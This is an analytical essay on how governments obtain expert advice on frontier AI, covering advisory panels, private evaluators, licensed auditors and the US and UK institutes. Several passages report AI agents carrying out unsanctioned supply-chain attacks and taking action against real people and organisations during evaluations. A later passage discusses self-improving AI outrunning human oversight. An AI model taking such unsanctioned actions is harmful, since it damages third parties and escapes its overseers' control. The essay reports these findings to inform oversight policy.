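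The safety report overlaps with the UN panel's work but focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, whereas the UN panel also covers subjects such as farming, schools and culture. A minister would probably learn more from the safety report about whether models can help with cyberattacks, but would do better with the UN panel's work when deciding whether to put AI tutors in village schools.

### Balance and openness in American law

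The United States has regulated outside advice for much longer. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industries were advising agencies in private. The Act covers most committees that include people from outside government and advise the President or a federal agency. Each committee needs a written charter, which normally lapses after two years unless the government renews it. Officials must announce meetings in advance and usually must open them to the public, who can also read the committee's papers.

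The Act requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work to be done. The EU bars company employees from its Scientific Panel, but an American agency may appoint them if other members provide balance. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security put the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on an AI safety board, along with academics and civil rights leaders. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025, after Trump returned to office.

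Balance is hard to enforce because courts have disagreed about whether judges can decide what a fair balance is, and officials choose which points of view count. Still, in 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing, whose members all came from law enforcement, had broken the Act's requirements on balance and openness. The openness rules also have gaps. Committees can close a meeting to discuss classified material, and working groups that report to a full committee can usually meet in private, so the public cannot see much of the drafting.

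Among these committees, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has the most direct access to power. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025, with up to 24 members. The outside members he named in March 2026 included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. The same year, the administration commissioned the council to write a report on AI risk.

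These members know the industry well, and a warning from them would be hard to dismiss as coming from people who dislike technology. But several would lose money if their advice led to strict rules. If they conclude that the risks are manageable without regulation, readers won't easily be able to tell whether that conclusion reflects their expertise or their interests. The same conclusion could be more persuasive from a council with more independent scientists.

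### Can part-time experts keep up?

The EU's timetable supports the complaint that panels are slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the Scientific Panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before the Commission's full powers began. Applications to join the panel closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months. The panel first met in person on 23 November and was still deciding the scope of its first work on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

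Reference reports can also fall behind the systems they describe. The UN panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow between three- and eightfold in a year, and the panel's full report is not due until 2027. Its members plan to issue shorter briefs in the meantime, as Bengio's team did in the autumn of 2025, when it published two updates between full editions. Such updates help governments follow a trend, but a panel that meets a few times a year cannot examine a model in the week before its release.

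Limited access to models does little harm to a reference report, but it is a serious problem for an expert deciding whether a particular model is dangerous. The EU partly addresses this by allowing the Commission to appoint panel members to carry out official evaluations on its behalf. Those experts would have the backing of the Commission's legal powers, which neither the UN panel nor Bengio's writers have. The EU panel is therefore most useful alongside a permanent technical staff, who can do the routine testing and call in specialists for hard cases.

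The choice of members is a more serious concern. A government can get the advice it wants without interfering in a report if it appoints people who already agree with it. Disclosure helps outsiders notice financial ties, but it does little about shared opinions. A panel made up only of optimists, or only of people who fear catastrophe, could have no financial conflicts to declare.

Selection rules can do more. The EU's open call and reserve list make it harder to give seats to friends, and in the UN system, officials reviewed the candidates while governments voted on them. Neither procedure guarantees a range of views, but under both, an official who wanted a friendly panel would need several other people to cooperate.

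The UN and the EU have sharply different rules on company staff. Malay Mail reported that the UN's members include Joëlle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Guterres said that all members would serve independently of any company, but the EU's rules would exclude both. The EU's rule is safer on questions about the risks of frontier models, because a promise to act in a personal capacity doesn't change who pays a member's salary, even if two people out of 40 cannot control a report. Employees of AI companies know things that professors do not, but the UN could still hear from company scientists as witnesses.

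A few experts also serve on several bodies. Bengio, who is among the most cited scientists in the field, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. His colleagues on each body can outvote or contradict him, but a government that finds the same warning in all three places may think it has three independent confirmations when some of the judgement behind them is his.

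## The case for expertise that governments do not own

Governments choose the members of these panels, decide whether to renew the panels' mandates, and control the budgets of in-house institutes. Critics regard this control as the basic weakness of state-linked expertise, because a government can rename an institute, keep its reports from the public or close it. These critics would rather have officials use expertise that governments do not own.

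Wallsten (2026) makes the fullest argument for this view in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that governments lack the basic concepts for deciding whether and how to govern frontier AI. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, so officials, engineers and military planners misunderstand each other. When nuclear weapons were new, researchers at RAND and elsewhere spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Wallsten credits these ideas with making nuclear agreements possible, and he wants a small private institute to develop similar foundational ideas for AI.

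### Why Wallsten distrusts existing institutions

Wallsten thinks politicians can change new government bodies too easily. The American institute started with only $10 million and, in his view, the next administration dismantled it within eighteen months. He sees AISI's change of name as a similar loss. He worries that older agencies, by contrast, become almost impossible to reform or close once enough people depend on them.

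His two examples support a narrower claim, that politicians changed the purpose of both institutes and reduced the American one's influence but left both able to test models. In July 2026, the AI news site Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that the White House had sidelined the US centre but that its staff were still testing frontier models. AISI, which has almost six times the US centre's funding, has also continued testing.

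Universities can also be unreliable hosts. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was among the best-known research groups on AI risk, and in 2018 it won a grant of up to £13.3 million. The Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising in 2020, declined to renew staff contracts in 2023 and closed it in April 2024. Wallsten blames a poor fit between a famous centre with outside money and a department that exists to manage professors and degrees. He also notes that some accounts mention controversies about the director. If those contributed to the closure, being a separate legal entity might not have saved the institute.

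Industry money can subtly discourage expert bodies from giving contentious advice. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together. It has produced a useful database of AI incidents, but Wallsten finds that it mostly issues guidance that everyone can agree on. He expects the same of any body that needs the goodwill of the companies it studies.

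### An endowed institute far from the capital

His own institute would have ten senior scholars, four junior researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year, and would cost about $12 million. CFG's plan for a "CERN for AI", by comparison, calls for €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

AI companies and foundations would give the institute an irrevocable endowment of $250 million, so no donor could take the money back after an unwelcome report. Spending 5% of it a year would provide $12.5 million annually. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. The board would answer to no university, so a faculty could not freeze its fundraising. Trustees' terms would end at different times, making it harder to replace them all at once.

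Wallsten also wants to put the institute far from Washington and Brussels. He argues that researchers who live among politicians come to depend on them for contacts and invitations, and that conflict-of-interest rules alone cannot prevent this. One senior employee would follow the political calendar and make sure papers reached officials before they had to decide.

An endowment protects the institute only after the donors have paid. Before that, they can bargain over its charter and first trustees, and Wallsten accepts that founders have more influence at the start than at any later time. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts, shows the difficulty. Meta cannot take back the $280 million it put into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board spends most of its time on individual posts rather than Meta's larger choices.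 Meta also paid in two instalments, $130 million at first and $150 million in 2022, and a trust that spends its capital will eventually need another gift.

The finances are also less secure than the main proposal suggests. Wallsten's detailed budget includes no endowment income and relies on donations, government research grants and membership fees. He also mentions a smaller endowment of $50 million, which would cover about a fifth of the costs. The Santa Fe Institute, the private research centre he takes as his model, once hoped for $300 million, but forty years later it regularly runs deficits. An institute in that position would have to please funders every year, just as the institutes he criticises do.

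RAND is an awkward precedent for private funding, because it did its famous work on nuclear strategy mainly with Air Force money. That history supports arm's-length public funding at least as well as it supports a private endowment. Wallsten acknowledges that RAND had great influence without democratic oversight, and that its assumption of rational behaviour contributed to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam.

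A secure endowment would also make a bad institute hard to close. Wallsten proposes regular reviews by outsiders, and says the founders should revise or abandon the design if the institute's work has not informed any decision after five years. But only the trustees could act on such a review, and a lack of money would not force them to.

### METR and the limits of voluntary access

Wallsten's institute would study companies and governments, so unlike private testers, it would not need access to unreleased models. One private tester, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, began as a team inside another charity and tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in 2023. Its best-known work measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people. The UN panel relied on this kind of measure to describe how quickly AI was improving.

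METR is funded mainly by donations. It has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. No minister appoints its managers or approves its reports. METR also compares the companies' safety policies. Wallsten cites the December 2025 update of this comparison, which found large differences in the risks the policies covered and the actions they would trigger. He values such work but thinks it depends too much on small teams to meet the need.

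However, a private evaluator has to accept the company's terms to get better access. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI had shared sensitive information and that the company's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR could have kept more freedom to publish by refusing these terms, but it would then have known less about the model.

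### Auditors with a state licence

Financial auditing is one model for giving private testers more power. Companies hire private accountants to check their books, and the state decides who may do the job. American legislators have begun to copy this model for AI, and call the auditors *independent verification organisations*.

California passed two such laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to set the rules for designating these organisations, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical skill and can stay independent of the companies they assess. A company may pay its assessor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

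The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, nobody may sell or carry out certain audits without registering, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains. Auditors will pay an annual fee, and the agency can remove them from the register for breaking the rules or refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. In 2025, the state estimated that running a register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

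Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. The bill's first version offered companies civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final law only lets a court take an audit into account, which is fairer to victims but gives companies much less reason to hire an auditor.

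The draft Great American AI Act would make auditing compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in the House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*, 2026). Every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire an auditor licensed by the US centre (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Audits would take place twice a year, and companies would have to provide unredacted documents (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

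| | Who approves the evaluator | Must companies take part? | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nobody | No | Mainly donors | The company, and the public when METR publishes |
| California's laws | The Government Operations Agency | No | The company, but not by result | The company; the state gets a yearly report on each designated organisation's methods and funding |
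| Draft federal act | The US centre | Yes, if large | The company | The US centre, and state attorneys general who ask; the public gets combined results |

By July, Transformer considered the draft very unlikely to pass in that Congress, partly because it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. Transformer also noted that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed their own bill, which requires yearly audits of large developers and public summaries of the findings.

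### The state returns as the licensing authority

Licensing solves part of the access problem by giving governments a new kind of control. In California, the agency's procedures for withdrawing a designation must require it to consider any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an organisation's "integrity, objectivity, or competence". The federal draft would let the US centre revoke an auditor's licence for obsolete methods. Someone must be able to remove a bad auditor, but methods in this field age so quickly that an official who disliked an auditor's conclusions could probably find an excuse to remove it.

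The federal version would also depend on the institution that Wallsten uses as a warning. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the head of the US centre, who would decide which private auditors could examine the largest companies. An administration that wanted gentle audits could get them without owning the auditors, by licensing the ones it preferred and publishing little about what they found.

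Companies would also keep some influence, since they choose which approved auditor to hire. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, even if no single payment depends on the result. Anthropic has suggested that governments could fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool, so that no evaluator relied on one developer. Google prefers an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). A common pool seems the better protection, provided the contributing companies do not choose who gets the money. Google's plan could suffer from the drift towards consensus that Wallsten sees in the Partnership on AI.

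There may also be too few auditors to license. In 2025 several business groups told California's legislature that the market for AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked common standards. They had an interest in delaying regulation, but AISI's early refusal to certify models as safe also suggests that standards were lacking. A licence can confirm that an auditor is qualified and honest, but the auditor would still need a reliable test.

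### What outsiders cannot see

Private evaluators without legal powers see only what companies choose to show them. State ownership does not remove this problem, since Britain's AISI also relies on voluntary access. A legislature can give private auditors access rights that AISI lacks, as the federal draft shows. Some questions need no special access, such as whether a company's later behaviour matches its published safety policy.

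Tests that draw on state secrets are harder to leave to outsiders. Governments can clear private testers, as they already do at FFRDCs, but officials can withdraw a clearance, and its rules limit what the holder may publish. An evaluator that accepted one would gain information but lose the freedom that made it attractive. It would be simpler to leave weapons tests to AISI and the national laboratories while private groups study software skills, safeguards and the companies' promises.

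### Donors instead of voters

Foundations do not answer to voters, who can remove a government whose institute ignores a danger. A donor who fears catastrophe can pay for years of research on pathogens and rogue AI, while questions about wages or schools get much less money.

Coefficient Giving, the RAND donor, was also the main funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which raised more than $100 million between 2019 and 2025, according to Wallsten. The foundation is also the primary funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on the US centre when it mentioned an idea from one of the foundation's directors. An official might read a RAND study, a CSET paper and a Transformer article without realising that the same foundation had helped to pay for all three.

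Donors can also support legislation directly. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, wrote to California's legislators in support of SB 813. Business groups lobbied against it, and both were entitled to do so. But the public should know when research funders also campaign for a law on the same subject.

Defenders of private expertise reply that a donor cannot pass a law. Officials can ignore a report from CSET or METR, and other researchers can check its evidence. This answer works well for a think tank but less well for a licensed auditor, whose judgement carries legal weight. Wallsten considers dependence on one donor as dangerous as dependence on a government, even for research institutes, and prefers several sources of money with legal protections on each. London's Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social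 effects of data and AI, has its own board and management but began with £5 million over five years from a single foundation.

Disclosing funding costs less than building an endowment. Each year, the organisations that California designates will have to tell the agency and the Legislature about funding changes that affect their independence. American law generally lets charities keep their donors' names from the public, so readers of most policy research depend on organisations choosing to list their funders, as CSET did.

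## Does closeness to political leaders bring influence or suppress findings?

A private research group can publish whatever it finds, but ministers are free to ignore its findings. Supporters of keeping experts close to political leaders expect the leaders to act on more of the experts' findings, while people who want more distance expect leaders to alter or withhold the awkward ones.

Closeness to political leaders can give a body influence and also suppress its findings. Suppose an institute in the Prime Minister's office discovers that anyone can trick the tax authority's new AI assistant into revealing other people's records. The Prime Minister withdraws the assistant that afternoon, then asks the institute to keep quiet because an election is near, and the public never hears about the flaw.

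The question is hard partly because closeness can mean experts' access to leaders or leaders' control over experts. Experts with access can tell leaders about a result before a decision and answer questions about it. Leaders with control can choose the experts, set their budget and decide what they publish. In 2026 the American government exercised a good deal of control over its AI testers but gave them little access to its decisions.

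### The US centre in 2026

The US centre is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, so its testers work at some distance from the President. But in April the White House stepped in to remove the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reported that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher, but named no source for that motive. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month.

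In May the Commerce Department took down a web page section about the centre's testing agreements with three companies, without explaining why. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a newspaper report that the administration had taken a more serious step in June, telling the centre to stop publishing assessments of what leading models can do. The newspaper report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The evidence that the centre stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence for the order, because members of Congress later asked openly about the lack of assessments.

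The silence had at least one exception. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a late-July joint assessment with the US centre of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The two institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. The US government had no reason to hide that result, so its publication is little evidence that the centre could have released a bad result for an American model.

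While Fall was director, the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which went offline. Such a decision depends partly on what the models can do, which the centre exists to find out. Its staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the centre's tests had little influence on the outcome. It described a contest among people close to the President, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the Monday after the White House's first discussions. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

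Transformer also reported that the centre played only a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its account of the centre's current work relies on two unnamed sources. Nothing in the public record suggests that a finding by the centre decided either case, but outsiders rarely know everything a president is told. The Commerce Secretary could have passed on a test result without anyone crediting the centre.

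Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, after three months in the job. It may be less significant than it seems, because a department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

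Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, disclosed that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity. The story did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

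If the account is right, the informality is itself a problem. A formal reporting line would normally come with written rules on what staff must hand over and who may change it. Without them, neither Congress nor a new employee can tell whether the White House only receives results or also approves them.

But the removal of Burns, the halt in publication and the Mythos decision all came before the reported change. Distance from the President had not stopped the White House from choosing the centre's director, and it may have made the centre's results easier to overlook. The events of April to July are therefore good evidence that political control can silence an expert body, but much weaker evidence that physical or organisational closeness does so.

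### Reasons for secrecy and for a shorter line to the President

Hsiao linked the reported June order to a wider push on national security. The concern behind such an order is reasonable, because criminals could use a public assessment that one model finds software flaws much faster than its rivals to choose which model to use. A foreign intelligence service could also study a series of reports to learn which attacks American testers can detect.

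However, this argument supports leaving out dangerous details and rarely requires withholding a whole assessment. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that tamper with software other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models had. That finding is important to a hospital deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent, and publishing it gives criminals little help.

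The secrecy in Washington extends to the rules for judging models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), describes an undisclosed framework that the administration uses to decide which frontier models companies may release. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued to obtain it, and the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. They revealed little beyond the involvement of two White House technology officials.

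Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the case, argued that secret criteria invite corruption and lead to mistakes that openness could prevent. Officials could justify hiding the test questions, because a developer who knows them could train a model to pass. That is a poor reason to hide what level of danger would block a release, which companies need to know in order to meet the standard.

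People who favour moving the centre closer to the President think it would gain prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News. They can fairly cite the Mythos decision, which Fall would have had a better chance of affecting if he had been in the first meeting. Senior officials would also have been less likely to forget a body whose staff briefed them every week.

Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the AI industry. They have reason to, because the administration had already stopped most publication and the President has resisted stricter regulation. Closeness is more useful to experts when the leader wants to hear their findings. If he mainly wants his views confirmed, a weekly briefing gives him more chances to show them that.

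### The Super Intelligence Force

Donald Trump had meanwhile set up another White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it. The Force is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. It answers to Trump and Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

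The other leaders are mostly senior political figures, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Clayton, a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, has no background in the tech industry, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have continued to advise the President.

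Clayton said that the Force had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. A newspaper account of the charter, which Cybernews relayed, gave the Force three narrower tasks:

- reviewing AI-related risks
- reviewing how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents
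- recommending how to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers

The third task probably rules out proposing new laws, at least as a main recommendation. The Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Consulting them could give the Force some legitimacy in Cash and colleagues' sense, but none of these groups can replace people who have tested the models.

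The US centre's testers know how frontier models behave and could supply the expertise that the Force lacks. Clayton has Congress's approval to run the intelligence agencies and direct access to the President. The November story did not say whether the unnamed White House office had anything to do with the Force. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House answered with a statement about the Force and the risk report that Trump had commissioned from his science council. That answer hardly suggests that the centre was about to gain influence.

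Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high". An adviser can hold that view and still take dangerous test results seriously, but a finding that supported delaying the newest American model by three months would conflict with the task the President gave him. If Clayton publishes the February report and cites his sources, readers will be able to see whether he used the centre's evidence on questions like this.

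### What AISI published after moving closer

AISI moved closer to political leaders in July, when it joined the office that serves the Prime Minister. If closeness suppresses findings quickly, some sign of it should have appeared in the following months.

AISI kept publishing after its recent move into the centre of government, and some of the results were embarrassing. It disclosed that during one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 23 October it published a follow-up on why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack without permission. The government could easily have preferred to deal with that failure in private.

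AISI's results also reached the developers. In July Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. AISI is larger and would probably find more anyway, so the difference reflects its resources as well as its standing.

These publications are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' prediction. But most of them concern companies, attackers or testing methods, so they do not show what AISI would do with a finding that reflected badly on a ministry's own programme. The incident report is the best exception, but AISI may have had little choice about publishing it, since the people and organisations the agents had acted against could have disclosed the incident first.

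Ministers have also tolerated openness on the understanding that the institute publishes facts and leaves the conclusions to them. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the report did not aim to recommend policy. This division of roles gives ministers less reason to interfere, but it also allows them to welcome the facts and do nothing.

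### The letter on self-improving AI

In November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, came closer to telling the Prime Minister what to worry about. Their letter, dated 29 November, concerned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had the letter published the next day.

AISI's argument starts with the companies' increasing use of their models to develop the next ones. The directors thought this had brought self-improvement without humans much closer in recent months. If each generation speeds up work on the next, models could improve faster than people can learn to supervise them. According to The Straits Times, the directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

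In the passage that Burnham read to the parliamentary committee, they wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that capabilities could outrun oversight on the current course. This is a judgement about the future, and AISI has not measured a system improving itself without humans. Burnham's own warning that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" sounds more definite than the evidence he cited.

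Some of AISI's measurements support the concern about speed. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. But faster progress on cyber tasks does not by itself show that AI can run AI research, which also requires choosing good questions and noticing when a result is wrong.

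Prime Minister Burnham announced on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers who can settle policy on behalf of the whole Cabinet. The committee will promote AI's benefits as well as manage its risks, so ministers will have to weigh safety against growth. With the Prime Minister as chair, though, the committee could turn a warning from AISI into a government decision without AISI first having to persuade several ministries.

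He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. He wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries.

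This is considerable influence over what the government talks about and over its diplomacy, but the influence on domestic rules is smaller so far. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. None of the announced measures would require a developer to submit a model or delay a release. The bill he mentioned covers the security of essential services and data centres, not the training of frontier models.

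The plan also depends on other governments. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argued in December that Britain could lead on the subject through the G20 but needed the support of the United States and China. Trump had said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even if AISI fully persuaded the British Prime Minister, it might still not slow any American developer.

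### Why did Burnham change his emphasis?

Burnham cited the letter, so it may have contributed to his change in position. He had been milder in September, when an opposition leader asked him about a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. He replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. By the end of November, he was talking about a tipping point.

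However, in the week before his statement, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. His office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI use, while investigations continued. Nobody had yet identified the attackers, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham also said that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined.

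On Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter's date, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked both what their research was showing and how worried they were. On Monday, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. Company leaders may therefore have shaped Burnham's view before he had the final letter, although his office said AISI had also been talking to him over those days.

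The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected several more political explanations. Andrew McDonald of Politico reported that Downing Street felt it had to show it was in control of the issue as frightening stories about AI became more common. Robert Booth of The Guardian expected Burnham to use the G20 to make Britain a powerbroker. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

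The attack explains the timing of Burnham's change of tone well, because it happened days before. AISI's evidence was already available when he gave his mild answer in September. Its estimate of faster cyber progress dated from February, and it had published a report in May on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee.

The attack on the benefits ministry explains the content of Prime Minister Burnham's speech less well. It gave him reason to order a review of cyber defences, which he did, but it doesn't lead naturally to a speech about AI systems that build themselves. That part of his argument follows the letter closely, and he could also have heard it from the company leaders. I can't say how much each influenced him, but most likely the attack made him want to act, and AISI and the companies told him what the larger danger was.

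AISI and the companies are not fully separate sources either. Most of the evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research comes from inside the companies, and AISI probably relies on some of it. Amodei and Hassabis could have given Burnham much the same warning without AISI. AISI added a judgement from officials with no product to sell, which a prime minister can quote to Parliament more comfortably than what a chief executive said by phone.

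### What surveys find about pressure and trust

A survey of about 200 academics who had done commissioned research for British government bodies gives a broader view than the history of two institutes. The GV314 Group at the London School of Economics published the results in 2014. Respondents described officials trying to get politically helpful results at several stages, from framing the research questions to commenting on drafts.

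Researchers can refuse to change a draft more easily than they can change the research question. The survey relied on what academics remembered and were willing to report, and what one person calls pressure another may see as ordinary editing. Its respondents also had university jobs to return to, unlike most of AISI's staff.

In 2018 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, surveyed American government scientists, whose position is closer to that of an in-house institute's staff. It wrote to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies, and about 4,200 replied, roughly 7%. Some said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, although nobody had ordered them to. Because so few replied, and scientists with a grievance had more reason to, the survey shows that self-censorship happens but can't show how common it is.

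Even if ministers don't interfere with a finding, the public may trust it less because of who employs the researchers. In Ipsos's regular polls on which professions people in Britain trust to tell the truth, large majorities trust scientists, about half trust civil servants, and fewer than one in five trust government ministers. A researcher at AISI is both a scientist and a civil servant, and the polls don't show which role people would notice.

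In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked 4,464 American adults what affected their trust in scientific findings. 57% said they would trust research more if the data were public, and 58% said they would trust it less if an industry had funded it. Government funding mattered much less, with about half saying it made no difference. The survey asked about science in general, and people may react differently to a report on an AI model they use every day. But the results suggest that the US centre could lose more trust by ceasing to publish than by taking public money, and that appearing to favour AI companies would also reduce trust.

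### What it would take to settle the question

Britain and the United States differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of closeness. Most leading developers are American, so the US government has more to lose from a bad test result. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI, and Trump has rejected the idea. AISI also has several times the US centre's budget. Any of these differences could explain why AISI's warning led to a speech while the US centre's assessments disappeared from public view.

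The link between closeness and influence may also reflect leaders' existing concerns. A leader who already worries about AI is more likely to bring experts into his office and to act on their advice, so close experts would appear to have a lot of influence even if moving them there had changed nothing. Suppression is even harder to study because findings that a government successfully hides don't appear in researchers' data.

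A better test would follow the same institute before and after a change in its position. For AISI, that means comparing its work before and after July 2026. Someone outside the ministry, such as the national auditor, could keep a confidential log of each finding and publish it after a few years. The log would need to record:

- which studies researchers proposed, and which ones managers or ministers turned down
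- what each finding said, when the institute delivered it and who received it
- whether it supported or contradicted existing government policy
- when the institute published it, and what had changed since the first draft
- what decision followed, and what reasons officials gave at the time

Suppose the log listed ten findings against government policy in the two years before the move and ten in the two years after. If AISI had published eight of the first ten but only three of the second, that would support the critics, unless the later findings were much more dangerous to reveal. The same log could also show that ministers changed course after two of the first ten and six of the second, in which case the supporters would have a point too.

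If unwelcome findings fell from ten to two, government systems might have improved, or researchers might have stopped proposing studies they expected managers to refuse. The log of rejected proposals would help the auditor find out why the number fell. But even a good log would miss ideas that nobody wrote down, so the auditor would also have to interview staff, including those who had left.

The most informative cases would be findings that went against what the leader already wanted. The November letter was not such a case. Examples would be a British finding that delayed a popular public service or an American one that delayed a leading company's model, especially if the government published the finding.

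## Can governments obtain staff, money and model access without depending on the companies?

Government experts must be able to reach an awkward finding before leaders can act on it or hide it. For frontier AI, that requires skill, money and access to models, and the companies have far more of all three than any public institute.

Optimists argue that a government can judge a frontier model without being able to build one, and that a hundred good testers with enough computing power cost little compared with most public programmes. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, makes this case for Australia's AI Safety Institute. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney (2026) suggests A$100 million a year, a tiny part of a federal budget of A$735 billion.

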